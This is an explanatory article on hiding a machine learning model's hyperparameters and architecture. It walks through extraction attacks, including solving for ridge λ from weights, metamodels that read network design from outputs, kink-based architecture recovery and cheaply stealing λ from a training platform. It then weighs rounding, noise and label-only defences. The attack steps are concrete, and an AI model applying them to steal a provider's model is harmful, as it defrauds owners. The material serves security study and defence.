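# Hiding a machine learning model's hyperparameters and algorithm with blurring, noise and random switching

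## What is hidden, from whom, and by which routes it leaks

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote. Companies often let customers use a model but keep secret how they built it. A customer sends in a photograph or a loan application and gets back an answer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that these answers, and several other traces a running model leaves, can reveal part of how it was built. Obfuscation tries to prevent this by making what an observer sees less exact or less predictable. The owner can round a value, add random noise to it, or randomly choose which model or method produces it. It is still an open question whether switching randomly between such methods protects more than using one of them alone.

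### Parameters, hyperparameters, architecture and algorithm

Ridge regression, an old method for fitting a line to data, is small enough to show most of the vocabulary. For a line through the origin it looks for the weight w that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ·w²

The first part adds up the squared errors on the examples. The second part penalises a large weight, which keeps the line from fitting chance patterns in the data. With two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), the best weight is w = 10 / (5 + λ). This gives w = 2 when λ is 0, about 1.67 when λ is 1, and 1 when λ is 5.

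Here w is a parameter, a number the model learns in training. The regularisation strength λ is a hyperparameter, which a person or a search program chose and which stays fixed during training. The algorithm is the procedure that turns data into parameters, in this case "minimise squared error plus λ times the squared weight". Penalising the absolute size of w instead gives a different algorithm, the lasso. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) uses the terms in much the same way, though it also calls hyperparameters "learnt", because a search usually picks them.

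A neural network has the same ingredients, but more of them. It passes its input through layers of simple units, and the weights on the connections are its parameters. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of networks to read handwritten digits, with roughly 16,000 to 2 million parameters each. A network's architecture is the type, number and size of its layers. These networks had two to four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by two to four layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The researchers also varied training choices, such as how many images the network processed between adjustments of the weights (64, 128 or 256). All of these are hyperparameters, including the architecture, because training adjusts the weights but not the number of layers.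 A language model's sampling temperature, which sets how much chance enters into its choice of words, is also a hyperparameter, although it plays no part in training.

Oh and colleagues varied enough options, including which part of the training data each network was trained on, to give 18,144 possible designs. Identifying one of them takes a little over 14 bits of information. Commercial models have more options, but describing their design still takes far less information than describing their weights. A defence that keeps someone from copying two million weights may therefore still leak the few bits needed to identify the design.

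### Why owners keep them secret

Finding good hyperparameters is slow. The usual method, cross-validation, splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been tested on. This is done for every candidate value, so choosing the value of one hyperparameter from twenty candidates, with five parts, takes 100 training runs.

Tuning hyperparameters tends to improve results. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of methods for data in tables, it consistently improved all eight traditional algorithms across 142 datasets. Tuning language models takes more computing. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports training 2,900 models over about 30,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and still describes a full search of every combination as too computationally demanding. *Predictable Scale* (2025),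 from StepFun, Fudan University and Megvii, used nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train 3,700 language models and find good batch sizes and learning rates (how big a step training takes at each correction).

They then published the resulting formulas for anyone to use, which suggests that secrets of this kind can lose their value quickly. They also found that values close to the best settings do nearly as well, so a thief may need only a rough estimate of a setting to get most of its benefit.

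Customers of training platforms can save money by stealing hyperparameters. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms offered two modes. In one, the platform searched for good hyperparameters and did not disclose them. In the other, the customer supplied them and paid less. Wang and Gong showed that a customer could pay for the search on a small sample of the data, work out the hyperparameter λ the platform chose, and then train on the full dataset in the cheaper mode.

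The third reason for secrecy is that knowing a model's design helps an attacker with later attacks that use adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a model give a wrong answer. Oh and colleagues found that such changes carry over better between networks of the same architectural family than between families. An attacker who learns the family can therefore craft the changes on another model from that family and have better odds against the real one.

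### Four routes out

Extraction means recovering a model's parameters, hyperparameters, algorithm or behaviour without the owner's consent. The model under attack is the target, and a copy that an attacker trains on the target's answers is a substitute model. Extraction accuracy is the substitute's accuracy on the target's own test data. Some papers instead use the term for how often the substitute agrees with the target, right or wrong, which Oliynyk and colleagues call fidelity. Neither figure shows whether λ has leaked. That requires measuring the gap between the recovered value and the true one, and a defence can lower extraction accuracy without widening this gap.

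Released parameters are the most direct route. Some platforms, including BigML, let customers download the weights of the model they paid for. These customers also have the training data and know the algorithm, so they lack only the hyperparameters. Training minimizes the sum of error and penalty, so the weights depend on the hyperparameter λ, and a customer can solve for it from the weights and the data without querying the platform again.

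An attacker who sees only the answers to queries starts with much less information. Security researchers call this black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, and grey-box access covers anything in between. A black-box attacker chooses the inputs and sees whatever the service returns, which may be a single label or a probability for every possible label. This attacker still always knows something about the model. For example, anyone who queries an animal classifier knows that its owner trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker is limited by the query budget, which is the number of queries they can make. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a service that allows 1,000 free queries a day and an attack that needs 3,000, so an attacker who cannot pay needs three days.

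A phone or other device that runs a model offline has to store a file containing the model's layers and weights. An attacker who owns the device can take as long as they like and run the model on any input without paying a fee or being logged. The model's owner can encrypt the file or scramble its structure. If that fails, the attacker gets both the architecture and the weights, which puts them close to the position of BigML's customer. The file need not contain λ or the other training settings, so those may stay hidden a little longer.

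A side channel is information that leaks from the running of a model, such as timing, power use or memory access, so rounding the model's answers does not reduce the leak. A deeper network, for example, generally takes longer to answer. The attacker must run a program on the same machine or get physically near the hardware. In the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues survey, timing and traces in the processor's cache revealed the architecture, while electromagnetic and power measurements could reveal the weights as well.

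Attackers also combine routes. One group in the same survey inferred a network's architecture from its electromagnetic emissions, then trained a substitute with that architecture on the target's outputs. An owner who has closed one route therefore knows little about whether the secret is safe until they have checked the other three.

### Blurring, noise and switching

Suppose a model computes that an applicant will repay a loan with probability 0.8675.

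Blurring means releasing a value less precisely than the owner knows it, by rounding it, reporting it in coarse steps or giving only a label. For example, 0.8675 rounded to one decimal place is 0.9.

Noise addition adds a random amount to the value. One draw might give 0.8675 + 0.0312 = 0.8987, and the next 0.8675 − 0.0204 = 0.8471.

With random switching, the system randomly picks which model or obfuscation method produces the answer for each query, user or period. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two methods above, it returns 0.9 on heads and 0.8987 on tails.

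The same arithmetic works on a weight in a downloadable file as on a probability in an answer.

Rounding affects honest customers as well as attackers, because both receive the same number. If a lender approves loans from 0.87 upwards, the true value leads to a refusal and the rounded one to an approval. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a whitepaper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue that a service can often return labels instead of probabilities with little loss of usefulness, since users generally do not need the probabilities. That seems right for an app that sorts holiday photographs but doubtful for the lender. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, make usefulness to legitimate users part of the defender's goal, alongside secrecy, and note that defences must also fit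 within limits on computation and delay.

The defender has some hope because an honest customer usually wants one good answer about one case, whereas an attacker wants a pattern across many answers. A useful defence would do little harm to each answer while badly distorting the pattern. Brink and colleagues hold that perfect defences are impossible and that the sensible aim is to make an attack hard enough that the adversary gives up.

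Hiding works before the theft, by spoiling the information an attacker collects. Detecting extraction involves monitoring queries for signs of an attack, and on its own it only informs the owner. Watermarking plants a secret behaviour in the model that should reappear in a stolen copy, so the owner can prove where the copy came from.

### Security by obscurity

Engineers have an unflattering name for protection that depends on keeping a design secret. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their survey of attacks on machine learning, set security by obscurity against security by design, where the defender assumes an attacker who knows everything and tries to build a model that holds up anyway. They give four examples of obscurity:

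- collecting the training data at varying times and places
- using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, such as several models combined
- denying access to the real classifier or its training data
- randomising the output, so that the attacker gets imperfect feedback

Noise and random switching are both forms of randomisation, an approach Biggio and Roli trace to a 2008 paper. They called it an open question whether randomisation makes it harder to train a good substitute model, and by how much.

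They also warned that obscurity "may not always be helpful". In their example, some defenders had tried to hide a model's gradient, which shows an attacker how to change an input to fool the model. Attackers trained a substitute model, computed its gradient, and used that against the original.

Suspicion of security by obscurity is much older than machine learning. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should still be safe after the enemy has stolen the system, and Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to using obscurity as the main protection instead of one measure among many.

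*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who decide which systems to examine. It proves that, when enough hackers are looking, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one. This is because closed systems are harder to examine, and people who expect a large payoff are more willing to make the effort. But the result concerns flaws, which an honest finder would report and the owner could then fix. A regularisation strength λ is not a flaw, and its owner gains nothing when an honest outsider finds it first. The theorem therefore doesn't support publishing λ, though it may support letting outsiders examine the obfuscation code.

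An owner may reasonably hide λ but, following Kerckhoffs's rule, should expect attackers to find out that the service rounds its answers or adds noise to them. An adaptive attacker knows which kind of defence is in use and adjusts to it. Against such an attacker, fixed rounding keeps only the missing digits secret. Noise and switching add another secret, the individual random draws, which can stay private even when the method is public. How well those draws protect the owner depends largely on how many queries the attacker is allowed to make.

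## How hyperparameters and algorithms are recovered from an unprotected model

In 2018, Wang and Gong derived a formula for recovering the regularisation strength λ of an unprotected model. It works for an attacker who has the training data, the algorithm and the model's weights, as a customer of BigML does. The formula does not cover hyperparameters such as the number of layers, which attackers recover by other methods, most of them less exact.

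### Solving for λ

Suppose an owner fits a ridge regression through the origin to three examples, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 2, 3 and 5. The owner secretly sets λ to 1. Training looks for the weight w that minimises the same total as before:

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ·w²

At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero:

−2·Σ x·(y − w·x) + 2·λ·w = 0

For these examples, Σ x·y = 2 + 6 + 15 = 23 and Σ x² = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Putting in the numbers and dividing by 2 leaves:

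(14·w − 23) + λ·w = 0

The owner knows λ and solves for w, which gives w = 23/(14 + 1) = 23/15, or about 1.533. The attacker knows w and solves the same equation for λ:

λ = 23/w − 14 = 15 − 14 = 1

That is exactly the secret value.

A model with many weights has one slope per weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Wang and Gong write b for the gradient of the loss (the part of the total that measures error) and a for the gradient of the regulariser (the penalty without λ). At the minimum, b + λ·a = 0. In the example, dividing by 2 gives b = 14·w − 23 and a = w.

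With 500 weights there are 500 such equations, and λ is the only unknown in all of them. A system with more equations than unknowns is overdetermined. If training reached the exact minimum, any one equation would give λ and the rest would agree. Training often stops slightly short of the minimum, so the equations give slightly different values. Wang and Gong therefore use least squares, which picks the λ that makes the sum of (b + λ·a)² over all the weights as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives:

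λ = −(a'a)⁻¹ a'b

Here a'b is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and b, and a'a is the same sum for a with itself. The result is a weighted average of the values from the separate equations, so small errors in individual weights tend to cancel, and extra weights usually help the attacker.

The method extends to other algorithms with small changes. The lasso's penalty has no defined slope at zero, so the attacker leaves out any weight that equals zero. Elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties and has two hyperparameters, so *a* becomes a table with one column per penalty, and least squares returns both values. For a three-layer neural network, the equations for the last layer's weights are enough.

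Wang and Gong proved that the attack returns the exact λ when the weights are at an exact minimum. When the weights are slightly off, the error in λ grows in proportion to the error in the weights. In the running example, an error of 0.001 in a weight changes the estimate of λ by about 0.01. They tested the attack on six public datasets, with values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For the regression algorithms, the estimates were off by less than 0.01%. Ridge regression gave the most accurate estimates, because a formula finds its minimum directly, while most of the other algorithms approach theirs in steps.

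The largest neural network in these experiments had only three layers. Engineers often stop training large networks well before they reach a minimum, in which case the equation doesn't hold. These results therefore provide little evidence about λ in a large modern network.

### When the platform hides the weights

An attacker who can only send queries has to recover the weights first. In the running example this takes one query, because the model's answer to x = 1 is the weight, 1.533. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions, adds up the weighted inputs to get z and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker reverses this with z = log(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights, and ten suitable queries are enough to find ten weights. Wang and Gong took this step from earlier work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, and found that the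 recovered weights were accurate enough to recover λ.

They then tried the whole procedure on Amazon Machine Learning, which did not show customers the weights. They trained a logistic regression with a ridge-style penalty on half of a dataset of 45,210 bank records and used the other half for testing.

Searching for λ and training on all the training data cost $1.02. To steal λ instead, an attacker paid for a search on a random 3% of the training data, sent 200 queries to the resulting model, and solved for its weights and then for λ. The attacker then trained on all the training data with the stolen value. This cost $0.16 in total, and the final model's accuracy differed from that of the $1.02 model by 0.92% in relative terms. An honest customer could have spent $0.15 on a search and training with 15% of the data, but the relative difference was then 5.1%.

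Using the model trained on the small sample does worse than stealing λ because the sample then determines the weights as well as λ. In the theft, the sample determines only λ, and a slightly wrong λ does little harm. In simulations, the theft needed about an eighth of the computing of the full procedure for ridge regression on the largest regression dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. The savings grew with the size of the dataset.

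In the Amazon test, SigOpt, a separate tuning service, chose the λ, so the researchers did not expose one of Amazon's own secrets. They reported the accuracy of the retrained model but not how close the stolen λ came to the true one.

### When the algorithm is unknown

*Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that extraction attacks usually assume the attacker knows the model's structure, or at least its type. Wang and Gong's attack makes the same assumption, and they say the attack fails when the algorithm is unknown. They add that recovering the algorithm and λ together may sometimes be impossible, because two algorithms can produce the same weights.

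In the running example, the lasso penalises λ·|w| instead of λ·w², so for a positive weight the slope of its objective is zero when λ = 2·(23 − 14·w). A lasso with λ = 46/15, or about 3.07, therefore also gives the weight 23/15. The two models return the same answer to every query, so queries cannot distinguish them.

With more weights, the attacker can often tell ridge regression from the lasso. Suppose a ridge model with λ = 1 has the weights 2 and 1. For each weight, the attacker multiplies the corresponding input by the remaining error for every training example and adds up the products, which gives 2 and 1. Under ridge regression, each sum should equal λ times the weight, so both equations give λ = 1. Under the lasso, each sum should equal half of λ, so the equations give λ = 4 and λ = 2. No single λ fits both, which rules out the lasso. Wang and Gong left to later work the question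 of when an attacker can recover both the algorithm and its hyperparameters.

Their attack also recovers only hyperparameters that appear in the total being minimised. This excludes the number of trees in a random forest, as well as a neural network's architecture, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples processed between weight updates).

### Reading a network's design from its answers

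Oh and colleagues recovered such settings by training a second model, which they call a metamodel, to recognise them. They first trained 10,000 digit-reading networks with known designs, which took about 40 days of graphics-processor time. They then discarded the inaccurate networks and added ensembles, groups of networks that answer jointly, for a total of 11,282 classifiers.

The researchers then sent the same 100 images of digits to each classifier. A classifier returns ten probabilities per image, one for each digit, so each classifier produced 1,000 numbers. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 classifiers to predict 12 attributes from these numbers. To attack an unfamiliar network, they sent it the same 100 images and gave its outputs to the metamodel. They tested this on 1,000 networks that the metamodel had not seen.

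In a stronger version, they also adjusted the images during the metamodel's training to make the attributes easier to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for both versions.

| Attribute | Options | Guessing | Ordinary images | Crafted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (the function each unit applies to its input) | 4 | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Dropout (disabling random units during training) | 2 | 50.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
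| Max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch) | 2 | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 2 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | 8 | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble or single network | 2 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) | 3 | 33.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
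| Batch size | 3 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | 3 | 33.3 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| Which part of the training data | 7 | 14.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

The optimiser and batch size are not used after training, yet the metamodel predicted both well above chance. Its mistakes were also mostly close to the correct value. For example, it confused two layers with three more often than two with four, which suggests it had learned something real about depth.

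With an average accuracy of 80%, a full description of a model will still often contain errors. Nine of the attributes define the 18,144 possible designs. If errors on these nine were independent, a rough estimate is that the attack with crafted images would get the whole design right about 22% of the time. Random guessing would succeed once in 18,144 tries.

Accuracy percentages are hard to compare across attributes with different numbers of options. In *AIRAVATA*, Duddu and Rao (2019) propose treating each attack as a probe and measuring how much it reduces the attacker's uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, an attack with 99.5% accuracy on max pooling reveals about 0.95 of a bit, while one with 60.2% accuracy on ensembles reveals about 0.03.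 Their own framework also combines several attacks, but it relies on subjective probabilities, so its totals depend partly on the analyst's judgement.

The attack needs few queries. With ordinary images, its accuracy levelled off at around 500 queries, so a service that allows 1,000 free queries a day would not slow the attacker down. For some attributes, a single query did nearly as well. The researchers crafted one image that networks with max pooling tend to label "1" and networks without it tend to label "0". From that label alone, they could detect max pooling with 94.8% accuracy. But crafted images look unnatural, so an owner who monitors queries is more likely to notice them.

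Oh and colleagues also tested the method on 19 public networks that classify photographs, from five architectural families. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a more realistic task than reading digits, but the attacker had only five families to choose from, and the metamodel had been trained on other members of each.

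A target may differ from every network the attacker has trained. When the metamodel was trained only on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested on networks with four of each, the attack with crafted images kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing on the remaining attributes. It kept 70% when neither the target's optimiser nor its batch size appeared in the training networks.

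### When the attacker lacks the training data

Different training data reduce the attack's accuracy far more. Oh and colleagues trained their networks on the same collection of digits as the target, which an outsider usually cannot do. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a metamodel of the same kind on networks that had learned from cartoons. It predicted the attributes of other cartoon-trained networks with about 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 40%, close to guessing, on networks trained on photographs or sketches.

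Their own method, DREAM, recovers part of this loss. The attacker needs to know only some of the labels the target can give, such as "dog" or "house", and collects pictures of these things in several styles. The attacker trains networks on each style, then trains another network to convert their outputs into features that no longer show the style. The metamodel then learns to predict the attributes from these features.

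With 100 queries, DREAM predicted nine attributes with an average accuracy of 48% to 57%, depending on the target's training data, against about 40% for guessing. A plain metamodel trained on the same mixture of styles scored three to eight percentage points lower. DREAM detected batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, with up to 91% accuracy. It did much worse on the number of convolutional layers, with 38% to 44% accuracy against 33% for guessing. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it averaged 47% against 28% for guessing.

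The preparation takes a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues put the time to train 13,000 small networks, at five minutes each, at about 45 days on a graphics processor. An attacker would need far more to cover the designs of large commercial models. An owner whose training data are private therefore already has some protection against this kind of attack, even without noise or rounding.

### Recovering an architecture exactly

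Newer attacks on convolutional networks avoid training a metamodel and solve for the architecture directly. They exploit a common activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As the input changes, the output of a network built from such units follows a straight line until one of the units crosses zero, where the line has a kink. An attacker can find a kink by sending an input x, moving it a small step δ in each direction, and calculating:

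f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2·f(x)

Adding the outputs one step either side of a point and subtracting twice the output at the point gives zero on a straight stretch. For example, a single unit that computes 2·x − 3 and replaces negative results with zero has a kink at x = 1.5. With a step of 0.1, the calculation gives 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 0.2 at the kink and 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 0 at x = 2.

When the input is an image, the attacker finds one that lies on a kink and repeats the calculation with small changes to different pixels. This gives a system of equations, which the attacker solves for the weights of the unit that causes the kink, up to a common factor. Earlier attacks used this method to recover the weights of convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker already knew.

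*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same weights also reveal the architecture. If a unit in the first layer has non-zero weights for every pixel, the layer is fully connected. If the non-zero weights fill a block of three by three pixels, the layer is convolutional and its filters are three pixels wide. The distance between neighbouring blocks gives the filter's step size, and the number of distinct sets of weights gives the number of filters. Max pooling produces an extra kind of kink, where two units tie for the largest value, and the positions of the tied units reveal the size of the pooling patch. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

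Liu and colleagues correctly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few more queries than an attack on the weights alone. They succeeded even when the network returned only labels, by using inputs on the border between two labels. The networks they recovered from end to end were small, with two convolutional layers, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a large commercial model. But it shows that an attacker can sometimes recover the whole architecture without training data or a collection of example networks.

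The method does not reveal settings that have no effect on the network's structure, such as the batch size, dropout or λ. An attacker who also has the training data could put the recovered weights into Wang and Gong's equation and solve for λ, if training ended close to a minimum.

Other kinds of output also leak design choices. *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023) predicts the loss function and architecture of image generators from the pictures they produce. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, studied small synthetic datasets that owners release in place of their real training data. They could identify the architecture and algorithm behind such a dataset by training a model on it and recording how the model's error changed. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive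 API Access* (2026) estimates the depth and size of language models from their public interfaces.

### How much the design helps a thief

Knowing the architecture can help an attacker train a better copy. Li and colleagues trained substitute models to copy a target digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. Extraction accuracy was 45.9% with a random architecture, 62.8% with the one DREAM had inferred and 68.5% with the target's own.

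A random architecture is a weak comparison, because a sensible thief would pick one known to work well. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that most of the methods worked without matching the target's architecture. In their own experiments, where the target returned only labels, they used 45,000 queries to copy a small network called SimpleNet. A substitute with the same architecture reached 90.3% accuracy, while a larger public network, ResNet-34, reached 96.3%. ResNet-34 had the advantage of earlier training on another large collection of images, but a real thief could also use a pretrained network.

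Using the target's architecture did not always help against ResNet-34 either. With 1,000 queries to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the smaller ResNet-18 made a better copy (82.3%) than ResNet-34 did (79.4%). ResNet-34 did better only with many more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose an architecture to suit the data available for the attack, regardless of what the target uses.

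Predicting the target's model family also helped only modestly with adversarial examples in Oh and colleagues' test. Examples crafted for several families at once made the target misclassify 82.2% of images, compared with 85.7% for examples crafted for the family the metamodel predicted. Hiding the architecture probably does little to stop a thief who has suitable images and can start from a strong public network.

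## Blurring by rounding and withholding detail

Rounding takes a line of code, needs no retraining and always gives the same answer to the same question. The model's owner can round the weights in a file that customers download, or the confidence scores in an answer, which are the probabilities the model assigns to its labels. Rounding more coarsely or returning only the label withholds more detail.

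### Rounding the weights

The ridge regression in the running example has a weight w of 23/15, or about 1.533, and an attacker who sees it can compute λ = 23/w − 14 = 1. If the platform rounds the weight to 1.53 before releasing it, the formula gives 1.03. If it rounds to 1.5, the formula gives 1.33, which is 33% too high. An honest customer who uses the weight 1.5 gets predictions about 2% too low.

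Theorem 2 in Wang and Gong's paper describes how an error in the weights carries over to λ:

Δλ = Δw'∇λ(w*) + O(‖Δw‖²)

Here w* is the list of weights at the exact minimum, Δw is the error in each released weight, and Δλ is the resulting error in λ. ∇λ(w*) lists the sensitivities, which are how fast the estimate of λ changes as each weight changes. To a first approximation, the attacker's error is each weight's error times its sensitivity, added up over all the weights. The last term is the remaining error, which shrinks with the square of the weight error.

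The running example has one weight, with a sensitivity of −23/w², or about −9.8. Rounding to 1.5 changes the weight by −0.033, so the theorem predicts an error of about 0.326 in λ, and the actual error is 0.333. Wang and Gong saw the same pattern when they shifted one weight of a ridge model trained on the 442-record Diabetes dataset. The error in λ grew in proportion to small shifts and with the square of larger ones.

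An adaptive attacker who knows that the platform rounds to one decimal can work out that the true weight lies between 1.45 and 1.55. This places λ between 0.84 and 1.86, and the released weight can't narrow the range further. But owners often pick λ from a short list. If the attacker correctly guesses that the list holds powers of ten, as it did in Wang and Gong's first experiments, the only candidate in the range is 1, so the attacker recovers λ despite the rounding.

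### How well rounding protected λ

Wang and Gong split each of their six datasets in half, chose λ by cross-validation on one half and trained a model with it. They then rounded the model's weights to between one and five decimal places and ran their attack. Even rounding to one decimal place changed every algorithm's test performance by less than 2% in relative terms.

That may not hold for other data, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its input. If a loan model adds 0.00004 to its score for every dollar of income, rounding to one decimal place sets this weight to zero and removes income from the model. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits avoids the problem.

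Rounding made the attack less accurate for every algorithm, but often not by enough to matter. For the lasso, the estimate of λ stayed within about 0.1% of the true value on every dataset, even with rounding to one decimal.

On the Diabetes data, rounding to one decimal multiplied the attack's relative error by 10¹¹ for ridge regression and by 10² for the lasso. Even the factor of 10¹¹ may leave a small error, because the attack on an unrounded ridge model has almost none to begin with. An error of one part in 10¹², for example, would grow to only 10%. Wang and Gong compare algorithms by this growth, which favours those with a tiny starting error. For a model's owner, the final error is a better measure of how well rounding works.

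They conclude that rounding works better with the ridge penalty (L2 regularisation) than with the lasso penalty (L1 regularisation). This is probably because the attacker estimates λ by dividing by the sum of the squared weights for ridge regression, but by the number of non-zero weights for the lasso. With 100 weights of 0.1 each, the sum of squares is 1 and the count is 100. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the rounding error more, so the attacker's estimate of λ tends to be more accurate for the lasso.

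This argument relies on the weights being small, but the weight in the running example is above 1. A lasso with the same weight has a λ of about 3.07. Rounding the weight to 1.5 moves the attacker's estimate of λ to 4, an error of 30%, nearly as large as the 33% for ridge regression. It would be unwise to choose a penalty for how well it hides λ without testing it on the data.

The effect of rounding also depended on the loss function. Wang and Gong tested support vector machines, classifiers that look for a boundary with a wide margin on either side. On Madelon, a dataset with 500 inputs, rounding to one decimal multiplied the attack's error by 10⁶ for a version with a squared hinge loss, by 10⁵ for logistic regression, and by only 10² for a version with the ordinary hinge loss. The ordinary hinge loss grows linearly as an example moves further onto the wrong side of its margin, so its slope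 depends only on which examples are on the wrong side. A small change to the weights moves few examples across, so rounding leaves much of the attacker's equation intact.

Rounding made stealing λ more expensive, but it still saved the customer money. With unrounded weights, a customer who stole λ using a 1% sample of the bank records needed about a fifteenth of the usual computing for a support vector machine and lost almost no accuracy. When the platform rounded to one decimal, a customer with a 10% sample used about a sixth of the usual computing and stayed within about 0.1% of the usual accuracy.

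### Rounding the scores

An owner who keeps the weights on a server can round the model's scores instead. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested this on softmax models, which extend logistic regression to more than two labels. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the paper's equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

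In an attack on logistic regression, the attacker loses much less information to rounding by sending inputs that score near 0.5. The attacker converts each score p into a value z = log(p/(1 − p)). When scores are rounded to two decimals, a score of 0.50 determines z to within about 0.02, while a score of 0.99 only places it between 4.18 and 5.29.

Rounding worked better for decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its score. If two leaves have the scores 0.8675 and 0.8662, rounding to two decimals turns both into 0.87, and the attacker can't tell them apart. For most of the classification trees they tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a quantity, since each leaf still gave a different output.

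An attacker who only wants a working copy needs fewer digits of the target's scores. *ES Attack* (2020) trains a substitute model on artificial images labelled by the target. Rounding the scores to two decimals lowered the substitute's accuracy only from 93.2% to 92.6% on photographs of house numbers, and from 80.8% to 80.3% on small photographs of animals and vehicles. On handwritten characters, rounding to one decimal weakened the attack, but the substitute was still more than 80% accurate even when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1.

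Honest customers can lose more than these figures show. Rounding to two decimals turns a fraud probability of 0.004 into zero. It also gives the same score to applicants at 0.871 and 0.874, so a lender can no longer rank them. If scores are rounded to steps of 0.1, or replaced by bands such as "low", "medium" and "high", a customer can still sort cases into groups but can't set a cut-off within a group.

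Rounding can also fail if an attacker sends a very large input. Suppose a service rounds the predictions of the ridge model from the running example to the nearest 0.1. The input x = 1 gives 1.5, but x = 1,000 gives 1,533.3. The attacker can divide this by 1,000 to get a weight of 1.5333, then use the weight to calculate a λ of 1.0003. The owner can block this by refusing extreme inputs.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, applied a similar idea to small ReLU networks. The original attack on such networks, which compares outputs for almost identical inputs, succeeded on eight of nine networks with little rounding. Rounding the outputs to steps of about 0.0000000005 stopped it on all nine without noticeably affecting users.

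The new attack compares inputs that are far enough apart for the answer to cross many rounding steps, but close enough to avoid a kink in the network's output. It produced a useful copy of five out of six networks when the steps were about 0.000008, and of one out of six when they were about 0.00003. With coarser steps it failed on all six, because it reached a kink before crossing enough steps. A copy counted as useful if its average output error was at most 50%, which is a lenient standard.

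Noman and colleagues suggest that steps of about 0.008 are safe and add roughly 0.1% error for users. But in a preliminary test on one network with an extra hidden layer, their attack still worked at that step size, with an output error of 11%. Owners should therefore not assume that one step size is safe for every network.

### Returning only the label

Withholding the scores altogether hurts customers more. A doctor would see "healthy" whether the model's probability was 0.51 or 0.99, and would not know which scans need a second look. The customer also cannot choose a different cut-off for cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

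Returning only labels makes extraction slower. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to extract a two-label linear model from labels alone, 50 times as many as with full scores. A quicker method concentrated queries near the boundary between the labels and took 827 queries to build a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. Softmax models took about 26,000 queries, but these would cost only $2.60 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

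Tramèr and colleagues also used labels to look for a hyperparameter, the setting in some support vector machines that controls how far the influence of each training example reaches. They trained copies with different values of this setting and kept the copy that best matched the target. Their copies reached over 99% accuracy with about 2,050 queries.

For image classifiers, the benefit of hiding scores varies widely. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) trained substitute models on a target model's full scores or on its labels alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the target and each substitute.

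| Images | Labels | Target | Copy from scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 41.9 |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 18.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
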